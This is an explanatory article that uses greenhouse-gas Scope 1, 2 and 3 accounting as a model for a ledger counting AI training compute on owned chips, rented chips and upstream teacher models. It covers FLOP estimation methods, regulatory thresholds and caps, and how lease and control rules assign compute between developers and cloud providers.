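# Scope 1, 2 and 3 Emissions as a Model for Counting Owned, Rented and Upstream AI Compute

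## The three emission scopes and the idea of a compute ledger

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of standards that companies use to count and report their greenhouse gas emissions. It divides those emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from extracting raw materials to disposing of its products.

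AI has a similar counting problem. Training a large model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and governments have begun to attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number. The developer may run these operations on its own chips or on chips it rents from a cloud company. It may also train the new model on the output of an older one, in which case some of the computation behind the new model happened earlier, perhaps in another company's data centre. A compute ledger records these operations, by developer or by model, for a regulator or treaty body. Carbon accountants have spent a quarter of a century on the question of who should count each tonne of emissions, and their scopes offer a pattern for such a ledger, with one line for owned chips, one for rented chips, and one for the compute already used on older models and the data they generated. This is an analogy,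 and its usefulness depends on the details of how the scopes work.

### Who wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and why

The name "GHG Protocol" refers to both the standards and the partnership that writes them. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, convened the partnership in 1998 and brought in businesses, non-governmental organisations and governments. According to the 2011 *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, the partners wanted accounting rules that companies everywhere would accept, as a step towards a low-emissions economy. They also argued that companies would benefit, since a company that knows where its emissions arise can find the largest savings and prepare for carbon regulation.

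The founding text, the Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (the Corporate Standard), appeared in 2001. Industries took it up early. According to WBCSD's *A corporate reporting and accounting standard*, the International Aluminum Institute, a cement industry group and others worked with the partnership on their own calculation tools. After two years of consultation, the partnership published a revised edition in 2004, which is still current. It requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 and makes Scope 3 optional.

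As companies gained experience with the first two scopes, they found that significant emissions lay outside both. In 2008 the two founding organisations began work on a supplement. Working groups with 96 members drafted it, 34 companies tested it in 2010, and an advisory group of more than 1,600 people commented on it. It was published in 2011 as the Scope 3 Standard, and a company that claims to follow it must report Scope 3 as well. The World Resources Institute's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Guidance*, published in 2015, reports that it took four years of work with more than 200 representatives. It amended the rules on purchased energy, and since then companies have had two ways of calculating Scope 2. One uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies them, and the other uses the emissions of the particular supply they have contracted for.

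The Corporate Standard began as a voluntary method but has since become part of law. The climate disclosure standard of the International Sustainability Standards Board requires companies to report emissions in accordance with it, and more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or plan to adopt that disclosure standard (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan*, 2026). California is preparing a programme that will require companies to disclose all three scopes.

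### How the scopes divide a company's emissions

Before sorting its emissions into scopes, a company sets its organisational boundary by either control or equity share. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions of every operation it controls financially or operationally. Under equity share, it counts a fraction of each operation's emissions equal to its stake. The choice can move an emission from one scope to another. For example, a company that owns 40 per cent of a plant run by someone else reports 40 per cent of the plant's emissions under Scope 1 if it uses equity share, but reports the same 40 per cent under Scope 3, as an investment, if it uses operational control.

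The next division is between direct emissions, which come from sources the company owns or controls, and indirect emissions, which result from the company's activities but occur at sources another company owns or controls. Direct emissions make up Scope 1. According to the GHG Protocol, a company has control over its direct emissions and influence over its indirect emissions.

Scope 2 covers the indirect emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that a company buys and consumes. The Corporate Standard's own wording, available in the India GHG Program's *Explaining Scope 1, 2 & 3*, covers only electricity. It also states that Scope 2 emissions physically occur at the facility that generates the power. This matters for the comparison with rented chips because the buyer records emissions that occur elsewhere.

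Scope 3 takes whatever remains, in fifteen categories. Eight of them are upstream, which means that they concern things the company buys or acquires:

- purchased goods and services
- capital goods, such as machinery
- fuel- and energy-related activities that Scopes 1 and 2 miss, such as the extraction of the fuel
- transport and distribution of purchased products
- waste from the company's operations
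- business travel
- employees' commuting
- assets that the company leases from others

The other seven are downstream and concern what the company sells or finances:

- transport and distribution of sold products
- processing of sold products by other manufacturers
- use of sold products
- treatment of sold products at the end of their life
- assets that the company leases to others
- franchises
- investments

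The GHG Protocol sets minimum boundaries for how far up the value chain a company must count, partly so that nobody has to trace every supplier's suppliers without end. The boundaries vary by category. For purchased goods, the minimum is "cradle to gate", which covers everything from the extraction of raw materials to the moment the buyer receives the product. For business travel, a company must count the fuel the airline burns but may leave out the building of the aeroplane. Emissions from this year's purchases go in this year's inventory, even if the supplier released them earlier. Anyone counting the compute behind an older AI model must also decide how far back to trace and which year to assign the compute to, since that model may have been trained using an even older one.

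The Corporate Standard, in the text reproduced by the India GHG Program, defines Scopes 1 and 2 so that "two or more companies will not account for emissions in the same scope". A tonne may appear in a power company's Scope 1 and again in its customer's Scope 2, but two companies should never both report it in Scope 1 or both report it in Scope 2. The stated benefit is that emissions programmes in which double counting matters can use the figures. Scope 3 has no such protection, and several companies may properly report the same tonne there.

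### A power plant, a steelmaker and a carmaker

This example uses invented numbers to show where each tonne is counted. A gas-fired power plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and sells all its electricity to one steelmaker. The steelmaker emits 4,000 tonnes from its own coal-fired furnaces and sells all its steel to one carmaker. The carmaker emits 300 tonnes from the gas ovens it uses to heat the steel for body parts. The example ignores all other emissions, such as those from gas wells, iron mines and the fuel the cars will burn.

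| Source of the emission | Tonnes | Power plant | Steelmaker | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burnt for electricity | 1,000 | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 (purchased goods) |
| Steel furnaces | 4,000 | none | Scope 1 | Scope 3 (purchased goods) |
| Ovens for pressing the steel | 300 | none | Scope 3 (processing of sold products) | Scope 1 |

In the first row, all three companies count the same 1,000 tonnes, each in a different scope. The plant burns the gas, so the tonnes are its Scope 1. The steelmaker consumes the electricity and records them as Scope 2. The carmaker has no dealings with the plant, but the cradle-to-gate emissions of its steel include those from the electricity used to make it, so it records the tonnes as Scope 3. The steelmaker also counts the 300 tonnes from the carmaker's ovens in its own Scope 3, because steel is an intermediate product and a company that sells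 one reports what its customers emit in processing it. The plant records neither the furnace emissions nor the oven emissions, because they come from fuel it did not sell.

Each row has exactly one Scope 1 entry and no more than one Scope 2 entry, as the drafters intended. The three companies' Scope 1 figures add up to 5,300 tonnes, the amount actually emitted. Their complete inventories are 1,000, 5,300 and 5,300 tonnes, which add up to 11,600 because some emissions appear in more than one inventory. The GHG Protocol therefore advises against adding up Scope 3 across companies to calculate a region's emissions.

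The repetition is deliberate, because each company can reduce the first thousand tonnes in its own way. The plant can change its fuel, the steelmaker can use less electricity per tonne of steel, and the carmaker can design a lighter car or buy from a cleaner mill. If only the plant had to record the emission, the other two would have less reason to look for ways to reduce it.

### The revision now under way

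On 29 July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would combine their corporate carbon accounting standards into one joint standard. The new standard will merge the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, Scope 2 Guidance and Scope 3 Standard with ISO 14064-1. It will also include a part on market instruments, such as certificates that companies buy to support a claim to cleaner energy or materials.

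The GHG Protocol's development plan of the same date estimates that public consultation on the draft will take place in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. A pilot test, if the partners decide they need one, would delay publication. ISO's members also have to approve the text, by a two-thirds majority of the responsible committee's permanent members and with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The GHG Protocol's December 2025 progress report, *Corporate Standard Revisions*, had scheduled consultation for mid-2026 and publication by the end of 2027. The partnership with ISO accounts for most of the delay since then.

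That progress report also describes proposals that are not yet final. The working group would abolish the equity-share option, so that every company would draw its boundary by control. It would also make Scope 3 reporting compulsory and put a numerical limit on what companies may leave out. If these changes are adopted, carbon accounting will be a better model for a regulator of compute, because all companies will use the same basis for deciding what belongs to whom and will have to report Scope 3.

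Scope 2 is less settled. Its consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and respondents disagreed about how companies should account for renewable energy purchases. In response, the GHG Protocol is considering several reporting approaches. The 2004, 2011 and 2015 editions remain in effect until the new standard appears.

### Training compute, thresholds and caps

"Compute" can mean the hardware that runs AI systems or the amount of calculation the hardware performs, and a ledger needs to record the amount. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that sustains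 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days, and 10,000 such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵.

Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model, but people disagree about which operations to count. A large language model is first pre-trained, meaning that the developer adjusts its internal weights on a very large and general body of data. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on data for particular tasks, use less compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and omit earlier test runs and all later stages. The European Union's AI Act instead uses a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. Inference compute, the operations a finished model performs when people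 use it, is a separate quantity, although for a popular system it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer is subject to requirements, such as reporting to the government or testing for dangerous capabilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The EU adopted a threshold in the AI Act of June 2024.

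A training-compute threshold appeals to regulators because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the compute before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. But compute is a crude measure of danger. The article cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute about every nine months, so a fixed threshold will let increasingly capable models pass beneath it. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny and providing a way to update it.

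A compute cap is a limit that training compute may not exceed, whether for one run, one developer or the whole world. A developer that exceeds a cap has broken a rule, while one that passes a threshold takes on extra obligations. To apply a threshold to a model, a regulator needs only that model's total, and it does little harm if some of the same operations are also counted in another model's total. Enforcing a cap on the whole world's training compute requires adding up all developers' accounts, and the sum means little unless each operation is counted exactly once. In the steel example, a world cap would need figures like those for Scope 1, which added up to the true 5,300 tonnes. A threshold could use a broader inventory, in which the carmaker's total also includes emissions from making the steel.

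### Teacher and student models

Older models complicate the count because they can supply training data for new ones. Training data generated by a model, such as millions of worked mathematics problems, is called synthetic data. The model that generates it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. In distillation, the developer trains the student specifically to imitate the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's finished answers or from its output probabilities, which are the likelihoods it assigns to each candidate for the next word. The probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they show which alternatives were nearly as likely.

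Researchers estimate that language models will run out of new public human-written text to train on between 2026 and 2032 if training datasets keep growing at current rates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes synthetic data as one of several ways developers could delay or avoid this shortage.

A synthetic dataset depends on both the compute the teacher used to generate the text and the compute used to train the teacher. The training compute is usually far larger when the teacher is big and the dataset is modest. The difference is like that between the energy used to roll one sheet of steel and the emissions from building the mill, which will serve many customers for many years.

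### A ledger with three lines

The example ledger below uses made-up figures for an imaginary student model. The developer trains the model partly on its own chips and partly on a cloud provider's, using synthetic data from a teacher model.

| Line | What it holds | Emissions counterpart | Imaginary student (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct compute | Operations on chips the developer owns or controls | Scope 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
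| Rented compute | Operations run for the developer on a cloud provider's chips | Scope 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Upstream compute | Operations that others spent, or the developer spent earlier, on models and data from which the new model learns | Scope 3 | 7 × 10²⁵ |

The first two lines add up to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the student's own training compute. Adding the third line gives its lineage total, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which also includes the compute used for the models and data that went into the student. If a law imposed duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, they would apply to the student only if the third line were counted, although the model and its abilities are the same either way.

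The columns match most closely for direct compute, where the question of ownership or control is the same for a rack of chips as for a furnace. Rented compute fits less well because a developer that rents chips decides which operations they perform, whereas a steelmaker that buys electricity has no say in how the power plant burns its gas. In that respect, rented chips are more like leased machinery than purchased power.

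Upstream compute, the third line of the ledger, differs from Scope 3 in a more basic way, because it is narrower in one respect and broader in another. It is narrower because it excludes downstream compute. The developer of a teacher model does not record the compute that others use to train student models on its output, whereas the steelmaker had to record the emissions from the carmaker's ovens. It is broader because it includes the developer's own earlier work, whereas a company's past emissions stay in the Scope 1 account for the year they occurred and never become part of its Scope 3.

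The Corporate Standard and the Scope 3 Standard describe a company over a year, while the imaginary ledger above describes a single model. That ledger is closer to carbon accounting's separate standard for single products, the Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard of 2011. A developer could keep both kinds of record. In a yearly account by developer, the compute for a teacher trained on the company's own chips would count as direct compute in the year of training, and the student would add nothing from it. In an account by model, the teacher's compute would be counted again for every student.

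The scopes also serve a less demanding purpose than a compute ledger would. Companies compile Scope 3 figures to find where they could reduce emissions in their value chain. The GHG Protocol recommends using the figures to track one company over time and warns that they are not designed for comparing companies. A regulator that attached legal duties to upstream compute would be comparing companies every time it decided which developers exceeded the threshold.

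## Compute on a developer's own chips

Scope 1 assigns each tonne of carbon dioxide to whoever owns or controls the chimney that emits it. In a compute ledger, the equivalent is an arithmetic operation executed on a chip. Like an emission, each operation happens once, in one place. If every company records only what its own chips execute, the records add up to the total computation performed, just as Scope 1 figures add up to total emissions.

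Direct emissions are the easiest to measure, because a company that burns gas in its own boilers has the gas bills and can multiply the amount of fuel by a standard emissions factor. A developer with its own data centre similarly knows how many chips it has, how fast they can run and when they were running. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that many large companies already log their compute by project. But the industry has no common standard for these logs, so two companies, or even two divisions of one company, may count differently.

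### Counting from the hardware

The usual way to turn such logs into a number of operations is to multiply four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U to companies that have to estimate training compute under the AI Act. C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieved.

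Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 35 per cent of it. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the Commission's method is to calculate each period separately and add the results.

The developer can read the number of chips and the running time from its records, but it has to subtract any time the cluster was down. If repairs took ten of the 90 days, the total falls to 2.4 × 10²⁶.

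A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Carbon accountants weight each gas by its warming effect, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore roughly double its recorded compute on the same chips in the same time. Erben and colleagues also favour equal counting, arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to what a model trained with a given number of operations can do. When a chip handles several formats at once, they recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format,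 which may overstate the total.

Utilisation is the least certain of the four. Language model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed, because chips wait for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. In the example, 20 per cent gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 60 per cent gives 4.7 × 10²⁶. An outsider who knows the cluster's size and the run's length but has to guess the utilisation could be wrong by up to a factor of three.

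Detailed logs from every chip would settle much of this, but they are hard to handle for very large clusters. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Failures seem to have little effect on total compute. When Meta trained Llama 3, failures occurred about every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1 per cent.

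A regulator can also check the chip-hours against the electricity bill. If the chips in the example draw 700 watts each, they draw 70 megawatts in total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, puts a data centre's total power use at roughly twice that of its chips, so the site would use about 300 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for half that would suggest that the developer had fewer chips than it declared, or ran them for less time. The regulator cannot work out utilisation from the bill, since a chip waiting for data still draws power.

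### Counting from the model

A developer can also calculate the compute from the design of the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are its internal weights. In the forward pass, the model uses its parameters to predict the next token, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

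C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Training a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1.5 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the 90-day run above.

The approximation works well for ordinary large language models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 per cent. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P has to be the number in use. If the developer freezes some parameters during training, each of those takes four operations instead of six. The formula becomes less accurate when most of the training texts are very long.

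The architecture-based method can attribute operations to a particular stage of training, but a regulator needs to know the model and dataset sizes to check the result, and developers often keep both secret. The hardware-based method reveals less about the model and works for any training technique because it measures what the chips did, but it cannot separate two kinds of work that run on the same chip. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method as the main one for regulation and the architecture-based method for rules that treat particular techniques differently.

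### How far apart the two estimates are

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 estimates for models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation that large.

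They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other gives 1.4 times as much, about 3.8 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean is 3.2 × 10²⁶, and each estimate is within about 18 per cent of it. An annex to the same study uses the harmonic mean instead. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by less than 2 per cent. When they differ by a factor of ten, the harmonic mean is little more than half the geometric mean, which would benefit a developer that had understated one of its figures.

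The Commission lets developers choose their own method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. The average gap between the methods can exceed this margin, depending on which figure a developer reports. If it reports the lower figure of 2.7 × 10²⁶, the other estimate is 40 per cent higher, which is outside the margin. If it reports the higher figure, the other estimate is 29 per cent lower, which is just inside.

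Reporting both figures does not provide an independent check if the developer calculated utilisation (U) from token throughput. Engineers commonly do this by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. When the developer puts that value of U into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D, so both figures come from the same calculation. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips.

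The accuracy needed depends on the rule. Compute thresholds are usually set at powers of ten, so a 30 per cent error affects only models near the threshold. Under a worldwide cap, random errors would partly cancel when all the accounts are added up, but a shared bias would remain, and every developer close to a cap has a reason to choose the lower estimate.

### What the site records and the model's total omits

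Some of the gap between the methods arises because they measure different things, and a data centre does much more than train finished models. The table below covers a full year, or 36.5 million chip-days, for the imaginary cluster of 100,000 chips. For simplicity, the chips run at 35 per cent of peak speed whenever they are working.

| Use of the chips | Chip-days (millions) | Compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | In the finished model's total? |
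|---|---|---|---|
| Training the finished model | 9.0 | 2.7 | yes |
| A run abandoned after 20 days | 2.0 | 0.6 | usually not |
| Experiments | 10.0 | 3.0 | usually not |
| Evaluations | 0.5 | 0.2 | usually not |
| Serving users | 12.0 | 3.6 | no |
| Idle or under repair | 3.0 | 0 | no |
| Whole site | 36.5 | 10.1 | |

The site performed 10.1 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly four times the finished model's total. Excluding the work of serving users, it still performed 6.5 × 10²⁶.

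Scope 1 would include an abandoned training run, since a steelmaker counts the emissions from a batch it scraps. The method Erben and colleagues propose leaves such runs out of a model's total, as most published estimates do. The treatment of experiments makes a larger difference. Developers train many small models to test ideas before committing to a large one, and the results improve the large model only through what the researchers learn. Evaluations, which test a model's abilities and safety, do not change the model. The Commission's guidance also leaves most of these experiments and evaluations out of a model's total.

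Idle chips perform no operations, so they add nothing to the ledger, just as a cold boiler emits nothing. They distort the count only if a regulator estimates compute from the number of chips installed. Applying 35 per cent utilisation to all 36.5 million chip-days would overstate the site's total by 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

Other differences arise inside the training run. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The chips perform those operations twice, but the formula based on parameters and tokens counts them once, and the Commission does not require developers to include the repeated operations.

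Estimates for OpenAI suggest that final training runs are also a small part of a real developer's compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI had previously estimated that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, but the division of work would matter just as much if it owned them.

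A developer's ledger and its models' totals can therefore differ even if the developer buys no chips, data or models from anyone else. They can also differ because several models share the same training. Suppose the developer adapts its finished model into a coding assistant and a general chatbot, using another 0.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each. Each product then has a total of 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the two totals add up to 5.6 × 10²⁶, although the site performed only 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations for both. If training runs from November to February, the ledger also splits the operations between two years, while the model's total counts them together.

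A regulator could ask for both the site's total compute and a breakdown by use. It could apply a cap to the total and use the breakdown to see how much compute the developer attributed to each model. If the amounts attributed to the models, after removing shared training, added up to more than the site's total, the regulator would know that something was wrong.

Carbon accountants are considering a similar breakdown for Scope 1. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an indicative poll in which 31 of 42 members of the group revising the standard supported requiring companies to separate their direct emissions into categories such as fixed equipment, vehicles and leaks. Ten opposed the requirement and one abstained. One critic thought it unnecessary because companies may already report the categories where they are relevant. Another member said common categories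 are better for comparing companies, while self-chosen ones are better for reducing emissions. A compute regulator compares companies, so it would need common categories. Developers that log their compute by project would already have much of the data.

### Subsidiaries and shared clusters

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses chips that presumably belong mostly to its parent company. If DeepMind were counted as a separate developer, it would have almost no direct compute, and any company could get the same result by putting its chips and its researchers in separate subsidiaries. A control test avoids this by treating the whole corporate group as one developer. Google controls both the laboratory and the chips, so DeepMind's operations are Google's direct compute. The group's account would also include other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show, which is another reason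 to record compute by use. Operations that Google's chips perform for cloud customers raise a separate question about rented compute.

Compute is harder to count when a site has several owners. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or data centre builders may own part of a site that it attributes to an AI company. This is true of some sites built for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and will be true of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. Suppose the developer runs the imaginary cluster but owns only 20 per cent of it, and investors own the rest. If compute were counted by equity share, the developer would record only 20 per cent of the 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for its model, about 0.5 × 10²⁶, and the investors, who did not train the model, would record the rest. Under a test of operational control, which assigns compute to whoever decides how the site is run, the developer would record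 all of it.

Under financial control, which depends on who directs a site's finances and benefits from them, the compute might count as the investors' instead. Operational control suits a compute ledger better, because a cap has to limit whoever decides which calculations to run.

If two developers run a cluster together, neither has sole control. They can still divide most of the compute, because the cluster's software records which chips it assigns to each job, and most jobs come from only one of the developers. No such record exists for emissions from a shared furnace. If the two train a model together, they would still need to agree on how to divide its compute, with shares that add up to 100 per cent.

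### Which developers own their chips

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measured capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | cloud companies |
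| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | presumably its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | presumably its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | the company itself |

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but Epoch AI does not know exactly how they split them between their AI labs and other work, so the ranges for those two are wide. Meta also rents some capacity. These are estimates based on company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures, and Epoch AI assigns ownership without a strict legal test.

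OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. By the median estimates, the two accounted for about 48 per cent of the five developers' combined compute, so a ledger that counted only developers' own chips would leave out nearly half of the total or assign it to other companies. The two could come to own more, as both are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in 2026.

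Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share is TPUs. A regulator could therefore obtain records for most of the world's AI chips from five companies, but customers run much of the work on those chips.

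## Rented compute: whose ledger it enters and who can confirm it

When a power plant burns gas to generate electricity for a steelmaker, the plant records the emissions under Scope 1 and the steelmaker records them under Scope 2. A ledger could treat rented chips the same way. The cloud company would enter the operations as direct compute, because they run on its hardware, and the developer would enter the same operations as rented compute, because it ordered them. The rented entries would show how much of the world's compute chip owners ran for other people. These entries matter most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips.

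The parallel with Scope 2 works for bookkeeping but is weaker on control, because the tenant directs the chips it rents. The cloud company powers, cools and repairs them, while the tenant chooses the model, the data and when the run stops. When a developer owns the site, one company does both jobs, so a test of operational control has a clear result. When the developer rents, each company can reasonably claim control or say that the other has it.

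### Cloud services and leased machines

In carbon accounts, cloud use usually falls outside Scope 2 because a cloud company sells a service that consumes electricity, not the electricity itself. Schneider Electric's *Recommended Inventory for Data Center Scope 3 GHG Emissions Reporting*, a white paper from an electrical equipment maker, therefore counts outsourced computing from cloud and colocation companies in the customer's Scope 3. If a compute ledger copied this treatment, a developer's rented chips would be recorded with all its other purchases in Scope 3, the only scope where several companies may properly report the same quantity.

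How a company counts emissions from a leased machine depends on the type of lease and on how the company has drawn its boundary. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the tables that companies use to work this out. A finance lease gives the lessee, who uses the asset, the risks and rewards of owning it. An operating lease leaves them with the lessor, who owns the asset.

| Type of lease | Boundary the company has chosen | Lessee reports under | Lessor reports under |
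|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Equity share or financial control | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
| Finance lease | Operational control | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |
| Operating lease | Equity share or financial control | Scope 3 | Scopes 1 and 2 |
| Operating lease | Operational control | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 |

Each row is consistent as long as both companies draw their boundaries the same way, but each company chooses its own approach. Suppose a tenant with an operating lease uses operational control and the owner uses financial control. Both then report the machine's emissions under Scopes 1 and 2. If they swap approaches, both report them only under Scope 3. Either company may also depart from the table if it explains why it does or does not have operational control.

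The same mismatch would do more damage in a compute ledger. If a developer performed 3 × 10²⁵ operations on leased chips, the direct entries of the developer and the chips' owner could add up to 6 × 10²⁵ if both counted the work, or zero if neither did. A regulator enforcing a worldwide cap could not tell from the totals which had happened, so it would have to set one boundary rule for everyone.

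### Who controls a machine that someone else runs

The group revising the Corporate Standard has collected cases in which it is hard to tell who has control. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #7* (2025) describes a ship built to one company's specifications. That company leases the ship, fills it with its own goods and sets the date and port of delivery. A second company holds the operating licence, supplies the captain and crew, and has some say over the ship's speed. The first company leaves the ship's emissions out of Scopes 1 and 2, arguing that it does not physically operate the ship.

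A cluster that a cloud company builds for one developer is much like this ship. The developer specifies the hardware and supplies the work, while the cloud company employs the staff who run it. The ship's emissions are hard to assign because the captain can burn less fuel by slowing down. Compute is easier to assign because, although a technician can delay a training run, the number of operations it needs depends almost entirely on the model and data the developer chose.

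Under the current definition, a company has operational control if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" at a site. This leaves doubt about a facility whose owner sets the policies and pays a contractor to carry them out. In an early poll, 62 per cent of 13 members wanted to rewrite the definition completely. One stakeholder pointed to an Australian law of 2007 that assigns emissions in steps when control is shared. They go to whoever has the greatest authority or, if authority is equal, to whoever has the greatest financial interest. If that fails, the parties agree in writing. A compute regulator could adopt a similar sequence for jointly run clusters, though it would probably want to consider who chooses the calculations before who has the greatest financial interest.

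### The proposed new rules for leases

Financial accountants have moved away from the old distinction between types of lease, and carbon accountants are deciding whether to follow. The newer test is whether the lessee has a "right of use". According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #7* (2026), a lessee has this right when the contract gives it substantially all the economic benefits from using an identified asset and the right to direct how that asset is used. The lessee then normally records the asset on its own balance sheet, unless the lease lasts twelve months or less or covers a low-value item.

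The working group is weighing three options:

- **Balance sheet.** Whichever company has the asset on its balance sheet reports the emissions under Scopes 1 and 2.
- **Right of use.** Whichever company has the right to use the asset reports them under Scopes 1 and 2, even if the lease is too short for the balance sheet.
- **Mixed.** Companies that use financial control follow the balance sheet, and those that use operational control follow the right of use.

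In July 2026 the members split almost evenly. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026) record 13 votes for the balance sheet, 9 for the right of use and 12 for the mixed option, with 8 abstentions. Leased assets were on the group's agenda again on 4 August, according to GHG Protocol's *CS Full TWG Meeting 8* (2026). The European Union has already chosen an approach in reporting rules that the European Commission adopted on 3 July 2026. The lessee reports the effects of using a leased asset as part of its own operations, and the lessor reports them as part of its downstream value chain.

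Some members objected that the exemption for short leases would push emissions out of Scopes 1 and 2 even though the machines ran just as they would under a longer lease. The exemption would be a serious flaw for AI training. A training run typically lasts two to six months, so a developer could rent a cluster for a single run without ever recording the lease on its balance sheet. Another member worried that companies could reduce their reported emissions by selling assets and leasing them back, without emitting any less. An AI developer could likewise sell a cluster to investors and rent it back the same day.

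The right-of-use test avoids both problems, but under it two companies may run identical calculations and record them in different places. A developer that reserves an entire cluster for three years probably has an identified asset and directs its use. A start-up that rents whatever chips are free for an afternoon has no identified asset, so its contract is for a service.

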